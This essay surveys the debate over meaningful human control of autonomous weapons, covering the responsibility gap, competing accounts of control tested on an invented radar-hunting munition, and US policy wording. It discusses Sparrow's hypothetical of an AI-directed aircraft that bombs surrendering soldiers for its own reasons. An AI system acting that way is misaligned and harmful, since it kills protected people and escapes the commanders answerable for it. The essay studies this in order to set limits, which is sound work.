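# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: the standard, its borderline cases and who answers for them

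## Where the standard came from and the problem it was meant to solve

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. It means the degree and kind of human control, over a weapon or an attack, that people consider necessary for the weapon's use to be acceptable. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. Diplomats have argued about its content ever since, mostly at meetings of the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it will be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

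### Weapons, loops and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nearly the same wording appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The experts added that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. So a munition that searches only for tanks is autonomous if it finds and strikes the tank by itself. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

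A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence or looking like a robot. The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy first fitted to a ship in 1980, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles, and it meets the definition whenever it fires without a person's approval. A remotely piloted drone whose crew picks every target does not. Some campaigners used to call guns like the Phalanx "automatic" and kept "fully autonomous" for weapons that did not yet exist, which makes older texts confusing to read beside newer ones. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross says that existing autonomous weapons are used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that militaries are loosening those constraints.

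People often sort such weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop" of decisions. Human Rights Watch's *case against killer robots* (2012) defines a weapon with a human in the loop as one that can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

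The scheme is useful, but it records only a person's place in the loop and leaves out what that person knows and has time to do. The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that the United States sent to Iraq in 2005, has an operator with a veto. Human Rights Watch cited the analyst Peter W. Singer, who wrote that the operator has about half a second to use it and that few operators are willing to challenge the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counted weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop, whatever their makers called them. A single machine can also change category when it changes mode. South Korea's SGR-1 border sentry needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Even a person in the loop can lack meaningful control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for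 CCW delegates, gives the hypothetical example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

Control matters legally because three duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to every attack.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only lawful targets, which the ICRC's casebook lists as combatants, fighters, civilians who directly take part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object's status can change with time and place, so a match with a sensor pattern doesn't establish whether attacking it is lawful.

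Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and governments differ over how to weigh it against the advantage.

Precautions are the feasible steps planners must take to spare civilians. Planners have to verify the target, choose weapons and methods with civilians in mind, and call off the attack in certain circumstances. Calling off an attack is hard when the weapon is out of contact.

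All three duties fall on people. The GGE on LAWS draft explicitly states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, not on machines. In a 2016 background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 spelled out the consequence that a weapon responding to the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the law, however well it performs. A commander has to anticipate that process when judging whether the attack is legal.

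How much must the commander anticipate? Take the sensor-fused artillery shell, which several armies already own. The commander positions a search area shortly before launch. The shell then looks within that area for, say, the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. The area is known and the time is short, which is a good deal of control. But the commander did not choose the object, and Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could give off a matching signature. "Grey zone" here means weapons and uses like this one, for which the standard of meaningful human control gives no settled answer. (Strategists use the same words for hostile acts short of war, which is a different subject.)

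### The accountability problem

Before the standard existed, Andreas Matthias described the worry behind it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which dealt with machines in general. He starts from the familiar rule that people answer for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts, could freely form a decision and had alternatives to choose from. This rule works well for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who runs it to specification accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

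Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses those records to steer. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the fatal turn depended on data the vehicle gathered on Mars. A lift that learns the traffic in an office tower raises the same difficulty. It improves by trial and error while in service, so its designers have to permit errors instead of removing them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, a class of outcomes over which nobody has enough control to be justly blamed.

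He accepted that the manufacturer could still be held responsible for some things, such as selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers. In a footnote, he also rejected the idea that statistical knowledge could restore control, because a figure for how most lifts perform does not rule out a particular error. That footnote matters a great deal when the machine is a weapon, because gunners know only roughly where a shell will land, and we still regard the officer who ordered the fire as responsible when it lands wide.

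In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the question to war and directly addressed the comparison with artillery. His first premise, which does not depend on machines, is that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians. He wrote that killing people when nobody is answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. There is also a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. Sparrow allowed for accidents by condemning only those means of fighting for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person.

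Sparrow then asked the reader to imagine an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face it when a machine did it.

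The programmer is the obvious first candidate for blame, and would deserve it for negligence. But if the makers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, which is part of what "autonomous" means. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

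The next candidate is the commanding officer, whom armed forces prefer to hold responsible. Sparrow conceded that if autonomy means only that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable, then using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepted the risk remains responsible. But he thought this missed what was new about these weapons, which armies want because they choose their own targets. If the machine really does choose, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for a decision outside their control.

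The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blaming something makes sense only if it can be punished, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough that, if we punished it and later found it innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. No existing or planned weapon came close to meeting this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it.

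Sparrow compared the result to the use of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and understand too little to answer for what they do. He expected autonomous weapons to occupy the same "grey area" between tools and moral agents. (His phrase describes the machine's standing, while the grey zone defined above concerns whether the people have enough control.) An army can still name the commander as responsible, but that risks a grave injustice to the commander, and naming nobody wrongs the dead. Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical.

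Sparrow's argument depends on the word "choose". He accepted that the artillery comparison is good enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he admitted that the stronger sense in which a machine "could" attack the wrong target remained somewhat mysterious. None of the weapons he described as already in service in 2007 clearly had autonomy of that kind, and a sensor-fused shell doesn't have it either. The argument is therefore strongest against a weapon that nobody had built, and it applies to present weapons only if something short of real choice can also take control away from the commander.

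Sparrow also considered the remedy that later became the standard, requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force. He accepted that this would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term but doubted that it would last, because combat keeps getting faster, enemies will attack the communication links, and the first country to drop human oversight will push others to follow. He also suggested that human approval might leave a version of the problem unsolved, even without futuristic machines. A fighter pilot may see the battle as a set of icons that software has labelled friend or foe. If a label is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot made the final decision but relied on the software for the decision that mattered, which was whether the target was an enemy.

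### A phrase that changed the question

Campaigners took up the accountability argument quickly. In 2012 Human Rights Watch considered almost the same list, with the manufacturer added. It judged that blaming the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody could punish the robot. It called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 had already called for a ban in March of that year in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, in which Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared such weapons to landmines because both respond with force to a signal, whether the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor.

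A ban of this sort has to define the banned machine, and governments could evade that definition. The British government told Parliament in June 2013 that it had no fully autonomous weapons, did not intend to develop them, and did not expect them to exist for many years, if at all. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces the minister's words.

The new phrase was also a response to British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors was only "a small technical step", and that this would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April as the Campaign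 to Stop Killer Robots was launching in London, criticised the gap between the two statements. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so if that is enough for human control, the minister's promise excluded nothing. Article 36 therefore added the adjective and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The paper listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for selecting a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each call for fresh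 consideration. Two months later the British government was still pointing out that a person always sets the parameters of its automatic defensive systems, which was the kind of control Article 36 had called insufficient.

By November the phrase had reached Geneva, where Human Rights Watch (2013) told the CCW parties that there should always be meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions. In a memorandum to the delegates, Article 36 asked what constitutes such control and at what point it ceases to be meaningful. The question applies equally to the missile defences and sensor-fused shells that armies have now, so nobody can postpone it by saying that killer robots are decades away. Article 36 asked governments to explain in detail how they controlled these existing weapons. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research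 institute, saw merit in the concept because it drew attention away from guesses about future technology and towards what people expect of those who develop and use the technology, and because diplomats could discuss it without knowing engineering.

It also suited governments that wanted different things. Article 36 later reduced the idea to two premises, that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable and that a human who presses a button on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not exercising control. Hardly any government would dispute either, and everything between them was deliberately left open. UNIDIR recorded that some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target, while others thought good design and reliable, predictable functioning could provide it without a person in the loop for each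 attack. A government that wanted a ban could adopt the first reading, one that was developing the weapons could adopt the second, and both could speak in favour of human control.

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counted at least nine states that referred to the concept at the CCW's 2014 expert meeting and at least 27 in 2015. Most of them supported requiring such control or wanted to explore a requirement, though they variously called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. The United States already had its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the experts' current draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36 thought the choice of adjective hardly mattered, because any of them would be vague until governments spelled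 out the control they had in mind. That is reasonable, but it makes the number of supporters weak evidence of agreement. UNIDIR noted an early warning from the analyst Paul Scharre that large numbers of existing weapons that nobody objected to would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014.

The strongest claim made for the standard was that mandating meaningful human control "would close the accountability gap", as Human Rights Watch and IHRC put it. They argued that a commander who chooses when a weapon fires on its targets can be directly liable for an unlawful attack. That commander also knows how the decision came about and can prevent it, which removes the main obstacle to liability for failing to stop a crime. And if the law required control, using a weapon without it would itself be an offence, whether or not anyone died unlawfully. Governments still dispute whether there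 is a gap to close. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, considered existing law sufficient, while other states wanted new rules to close the gap.

The promise is plausible for the case it was meant for, a commander who picks the targets and can stop the attack. It is much less obvious for a commander who sets the area and time but lets a sensor select the target, or for an officer who looks at a file for a few seconds before approving a target proposed by software. Each has only partial control. If the attack burns a school bus, it is unclear whether that commander or officer is responsible, or whether there is again a gap in which no one is.

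## Accounts of what makes human control meaningful

Whether partial control is enough depends on what a person has to control, who that person is, and when the control has to operate. There are at least five worked-out answers, and they differ on whether a commander who leaves the choice of target to a sensor has meaningful control.

In an invented case, a commander expects enemy air-defence radars somewhere in a patch of farmland ten kilometres across, with a village and a road in it, and launches a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that it treats as a target, is the signal of one type of enemy radar. It circles for up to thirty minutes and dives on the first transmitter that matches. If nothing matches in that time, it blows itself up in the air. Nobody picks out a particular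 radar, and nobody can call the munition back after launch.

### Judgement over each attack

In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, developed the organisation's position in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from tools in general. A tool turns a user's intention into an outcome in a particular setting, so controlling it means knowing what you want, what the tool does and what the setting contains.

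Roff and Moyes derived four elements of control from this. The technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. Users need accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the context. Someone has to judge and act while that information is still current, and timely intervention must be possible afterwards. Finally, the commander must be accountable, and so must the organisations that built the weapon and supplied the intelligence. Each element is a matter of degree. Roff and Moyes expected governments to decide how much of each is enough, and thought the choice would be political.

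Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Article 36 argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. A large stretch of sea can still be easier to know than a small stretch of land.

On this account, a commander at the tactical level, where particular strikes happen, must control each individual attack. If officers applied the law only to a whole operation, they could approve it on its broad expected results even if many of its strikes were unlawful on their own. Roff and Moyes concluded that orders from a higher headquarters can't make up for missing tactical control, and kept Article 36's rule that each new attack needs a fresh human decision. Design and training before a war and investigations after it support the commander's control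 but don't replace it.

The radar-hunting munition does fairly well here. It has one warhead, so it cannot go on to a second attack, and the boundary and timer limit its use to a place and period the commander can know about. But Article 36 also held that people must make a legal judgement about a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. The commander can do that if intelligence placed a particular battery in the area that morning, but has no specific objective to judge if just hoping that something will transmit.

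The lack of a way to recall the weapon is harder to assess. Article 36 thought that a weapon operating for a longer period may need one, but did not say how long. Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by a person or by another system or process, so the self-destruct timer might count, although it cannot react to a bus that stops beside the radar.

Military lawyers object that the standard may only restate existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* notes that the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects, so listing this as an element of control adds nothing. If the law already requires the other elements too, the standard as a whole adds nothing.

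Article 36 argues that the law applies to each attack but doesn't fix how big an attack may be. An army with weapons that can search for and strike one class of object across a province will be tempted to call the whole operation a single attack, and its commanders could then satisfy the law with a very general forecast. Requiring human control over each attack is meant to prevent this. That is a good reason to want something beyond the existing rules, but Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time the strikes in one attack may be. On most readings, one munition operating over ten kilometres for thirty minutes is one attack, but twenty launched together over the same ground might be one attack or twenty.

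Roff has since complained, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that people misread the idea. Writing the week after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff insisted that meaningful human control is a set of processes and rules and was never physical control of the weapon. Nobody has physical control of an arrow after releasing it. Demanding a human finger on the trigger could also lead an army to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm. Roff even allowed that the standard might permit an aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses threats, selects a munition, fires it and flies home. That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 demand for human judgement on every attack, unless the whole sortie counts as one attack.

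### Control as soldiers already exercise it

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) asked how much control people have over the weapons they use now. They expanded on Scharre's earlier warning about minimum standards, using as an example the standards that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, proposed in 2014. These require a commander to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since the attack was planned, and a means of quickly suspending it. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that a thrown stone could never be called back. Because almost no weapon in history has met this definition, it can't identify what is new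 about autonomy.

Human control over weapons varies widely in present practice. A soldier who enters a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then steers the missile. At least 30 countries had supervised defences like the Phalanx, where people set the rules and watch but don't approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre judged that humans had meaningful control in all these cases, and looked for what they had in common.

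Horowitz and Scharre identified three components of meaningful human control: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they know how it behaves. "Fire and forget" missiles qualify because a trained crew understands their limits before launch. On this account, people control the use of the weapon mostly up to the moment of release. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether that control has to cover each attack or whether a senior commander could exercise it by setting the rules of engagement.

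The radar hunter passes this test fairly easily. The commander must know how the munition recognises a signal and have good reason to think that transmitters of that type in that area are military. The crew must have trained with it, and someone must have tested it. The munition cannot be recalled after launch, but this does not count against it, because Horowitz and Scharre considered a requirement to abort or retarget a launched weapon infeasible and unprecedented.

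The precedent may not carry over. Someone who throws a stone chooses the target, and the stone reaches it within seconds, whereas the munition may strike something nobody chose half an hour after launch. That interval is a large part of what autonomy adds, and an argument from slings and catapults leaves it out. Reading the standard off current practice is also circular, because it assumes that current practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defences as controlled, but their footnotes cite an incident involving a very similar system, the US Patriot, as a real example of a weapon striking the wrong target with perhaps no human responsible. In 2003 a Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq and killed the pilots.

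They can reply that the test is whether people know enough to judge the lawfulness of what they do, not whether there is precedent. A long wait fails that test if the information is out of date by the time of the strike. People who rely on others still have to use their own judgement, because each person answers for their own part. This reply works, but it brings them close to Article 36, whose original demand for "adequate" information they endorsed. The main remaining disagreement is whether a commander who can't call the weapon off can still know enough half an hour after launch.

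### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its idea of control from the literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, even if the action has causes they did not choose. For someone to have guidance control, the mechanism that produced the action must be their own and must respond to reasons across a good range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know they ought to help but be unable to go outside, because their mechanism registers the reason but does not produce the action.

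Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control from this view.

The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To make this exact they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that it matters whether children are present at a target. A system tracks that fact if both of these hold:

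- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

The word "would" matters because a good record on the cases that happened to come up isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and got new pictures right. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The practical half of tracking requires the weapon's behaviour to change if the facts change in a way that gives the commander a reason to stop.

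The munition fails this test. The relevant fact is whether the transmitter belongs to an enemy air-defence unit. If it does and is switched on, the munition will probably find a match. But the munition may also find a match if it doesn't, because friendly troops may have captured a set of the same type, or a civilian set may give off a similar signal. Their military example has the same structure. They write that in the Falklands war a British Goalkeeper gun classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies usually used that type, although Argentina had fired it. (The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy acquired Goalkeeper after that war, but the logic doesn't depend on it.) The munition also fails the practical half of the test, because it would fly on even if the radar's crew surrendered and gave the commander a reason to stop.

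A commander can partly solve this problem by choosing where to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers can improve tracking by simplifying the environment, as when a city gives driverless cars their own lanes. If the farmland contains no other transmitter like the enemy's, the possibilities in which tracking fails become remote. Deciding how remote they must be requires a reasonable threshold, which the theory does not supply.

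The other condition, tracing, draws on the example of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. For a weapon, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, both the system's capabilities and possible effects and the fact that others may legitimately hold that same person responsible for those effects.

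The requirement that a single person meet both parts of the condition is easy to miss but important. The munition's engineers might know that it can't tell a captured radar from an enemy one, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander might accept full responsibility for the attack, but believe that the munition recognises "enemy radars". Everyone is conscientious, but no one meets both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such a case involves a responsibility gap and no meaningful human control.

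They raised this against Mark Roorda's argument that a commander who properly follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps control even if no operator takes part in the attack. They agreed that control doesn't require a person close to the strike in space or time, but doubted that procedures alone would give commanders the understanding they need. Drawing on the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that battlespace, whether it could be switched off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

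So people control the behaviour of the whole system, and they may do so from any point between the design office and the command post. It is harder to say whose reasons the system has to track. Suppose the commander knows that the munition will strike any matching transmitter, including the one at a civilian airfield, and launches it anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that both conditions can hold here, because the weapon is doing what the person who deployed it wants. A reckless commander who understands the weapon can therefore have meaningful control, while a decent one who overestimates the weapon lacks it.

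As an account of responsibility, this is less strange than it may seem. They say that control is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use, and that the reckless commander is plainly guilty, so there is no responsibility gap. The law of war condemns the attack on other grounds. But they use "relevant reasons" in two ways. The term means the reasons international law requires people to act on when they argue that current robots fail the tracking condition, but whatever reasons the commander acts on when they discuss the unlawful attack. A weapon can meet the condition under one meaning and fail it under the other. They acknowledge that people who accept the condition may still disagree about whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the norms.

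### Limits on the weapon, the place and the crew

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) gave a more practical account in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They drew on a two-day workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They argued that the user is uncertain about the strike because the environment triggers the weapon. On their account, control means reducing that uncertainty or compensating for it, and they sorted the ways of doing so into three groups.

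| Kind of measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon's use | Type of target, search area, operating time, size of the explosion, a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down |
| Control of the environment | Using the weapon where there are no civilians, exclusion zones, barriers, warnings |
| Human-machine interaction | Supervising the weapon, vetoing a strike, switching the weapon off, training the crew |

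Users, meaning everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, must control the weapon's use and its effects in that specific attack. Boulanin and colleagues' two-part test requires users to be reasonably certain what the weapon will do in the environment of the attack, and to exercise their own judgement and intent over the use of force, with real influence over how the weapon functions.

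Some lawyers think an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, whether or not a sensor has found it. Our munition's attack therefore lasts up to thirty minutes, and throughout that time its users must call it off if the target proves not to be military. They can't do that without a way to recall the munition.

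Boulanin and colleagues thought that weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision, or direct human control, in all circumstances, because a person's legal status can change from moment to moment. For weapons aimed at objects, they allowed narrow exceptions where limits on the weapon and the environment already give enough certainty. A munition that attacks air-defence radars is a better candidate for an exception than one that attacks bridges, because a bridge becomes a military target only through its use or location. But a radar's surroundings can change even if its status doesn't. The munition might be acceptable without supervision over open water or a cleared zone, but over farmland with a road and a village, it would need someone watching and able to stop it when it was near the village.

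Supervision is expensive, however. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to run robots safely:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One munition with one payload would need three people. The more likely an enemy is to jam the link those people depend on, the more the commander has to rely on tight limits on the weapon itself.

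An obvious objection is that the test lists kinds of control without saying how much of each is needed. The workshop showed that no single combination of measures suits every attack, and two armies could apply the test in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the village. (Amoroso and Tamburrini, who develop their own approach in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, prefer a default rule.) Boulanin and colleagues would answer that international rules can still limit particular types of weapon and the circumstances of their use, and that the rules would not go out of date because none of the three groups depends on a particular technology. They also reported that experts who disagreed about whether better machines could one day take over much of the user's role agreed that users need, at a minimum, all three kinds of control. This agreement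 is useful for deciding what to negotiate about, though "reasonable certainty" remains as open to interpretation as "meaningful" was.

### Control spread over the targeting process

Each account so far gives an important role to someone near the attack. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof doubted that this person has much control even in ordinary bombing. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC blog, drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to reconstruct a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

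Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the target. Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot normally doesn't confirm it by eye. The computer suggests the best time for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. The pilot has gathered no intelligence and made no legal analysis. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that work at headquarters, where they checked and approved the target.

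The pilot's role looks uncomfortably like that of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, though one can argue that it differs because the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do to it. Ekelhof thought this argument focused on the wrong person, because control in a modern military is distributed over many people, and sometimes machines, at different stages of targeting. On this view, the useful question is whether the organisation controls its critical targeting decisions.

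Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* counts software developers, as well as commanders and operators, among the people who exercise judgement over a weapon. Developers do so when they select training data and design the operator's screen. Unrepresentative data may cause the weapon to misidentify targets, and a poorly designed screen may overload operators or bias their decisions. Commanders exercise judgement when they restrict the area and time in which the weapon operates and the types of target it may attack. Operators guide, observe and stop the weapon, but fatigue, excessive trust in the machine and the speed of events limit what they can do. In some ways they have the least control of anyone, so on this view a commander's restrictions can achieve more than a last-minute veto.

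For the radar hunter, this means identifying who chose the signal profile, who tested it against civilian transmitters, and who checked the farmland for other radars, estimated the harm to the village and settled on thirty minutes. If the army can name these people, and they did the work properly, the lack of a recall is a weakness in one layer and does not necessarily rule out meaningful control.

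Control spread this widely risks becoming impossible to locate. Roff and Moyes had already rejected pointing to a human at a higher level of command, and Boulanin and colleagues held that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control measures at the point of use. To address this risk, the Just Security essay insists that governments specify who exercises judgement, where and when, rather than rely on vague assurances. Ekelhof likewise kept meaningful human control as a threshold of acceptable behaviour, provided that people apply it to the distributed process.

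That answers the charge of vagueness, but the F-16 case does not settle the munition case. In the F-16 mission, somebody looked at the compound, approved an attack on it and estimated the harm around it. The pilot's ignorance is tolerable because a colleague knows what the pilot does not. In the radar case, developers chose a signal and a commander chose an area, but quite possibly no one looked at what the munition hit or what stood beside it. If no one did, combining everyone's contributions does not supply the missing judgement about that attack.

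### Where the verdicts part

| Account | What people control | Who, and when | The radar hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36; Roff and Moyes | The individual attack | Tactical commander, at launch and with a chance to intervene | Controlled if sent after a known battery, doubtful if sent after any match |
| Horowitz and Scharre | The use of the weapon | Operators and commanders, mostly before release | Controlled, given good information, testing and training |
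| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The behaviour of the whole system | At least one person who meets both parts of tracing, from design to use | Uncontrolled if a harmless transmitter could match, or if nobody meets both parts |
| Boulanin and colleagues | The weapon's use and effects in a specific attack | Users, above all from activation to the end of the attack | Needs supervision and a recall near the village, perhaps not over empty ground |
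| Ekelhof; Just Security | The targeting process | Many people, from design to strike | Controlled if identifiable people made each necessary judgement |

Small changes to the example affect these verdicts differently. If a data link lets an operator abort the attack, Boulanin and colleagues' main worry about the village shrinks, but Horowitz and Scharre's verdict doesn't change. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the link helps only if the operator can see the facts that matter, and a screen that shows only a radar signal won't reveal a surrender. If the commander has fresh intelligence about one battery, Article 36's hesitation largely goes away, but a captured radar with the same signal is as much of a problem for tracking as before. If the thirty minutes become a day, almost everyone is less comfortable, including Horowitz and Scharre, because what the commander knew at launch will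 no longer be true.

Most of the disagreement is about whether somebody has to judge the particular object that the weapon strikes, or whether it is enough to judge in advance that anything matching the profile, in that place and during that half hour, will be a lawful target. Article 36 leans towards requiring a judgement about the particular object. Horowitz and Scharre can accept the advance judgement, and so can Boulanin and colleagues where the target and its surroundings are stable enough. Combining the elements of these accounts doesn't settle the disagreement. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) joins many of them into one sequence, in which awareness informs the choice of weapon and the control of its surroundings, awareness and control of the surroundings make prediction possible, and all of these lead to accountability. The sequence is a sensible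 order of work for a commander, but people who agree on every step can still disagree about how much the commander must be able to predict. The commander in the example can predict only that the munition will hit a transmitter of a certain type somewhere in ten kilometres of farmland.

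## How governments have worded the requirement

Governments have faced the same question, whether a judgement made in advance is enough, and have mostly argued over it through their choice of words. "Judgment" can describe a commander's decision before launch, while "control" suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards. Much of the official language since 2012 favours one of those words, avoids both, or combines them in a way that each side can interpret as it likes.

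### Judgment, interaction and control

The United States chose the word "judgment" before Article 36 coined "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words when it reissued the directive in January 2023. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon.

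This is a rule about design, since the weapon has to allow people to exercise judgment. It doesn't specify what they must judge, which could be a particular target or just the decision to launch. The radar-hunting munition from the previous section would therefore meet the rule fairly easily, because the wording requires only the commander's judgment before launch.

The directive has stricter requirements, though. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces receive them, but supervised defences against missile attacks on ships and bases are exempt. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, which explains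 why these rules are close to his and Horowitz's account, in which people exercise control mostly before release.

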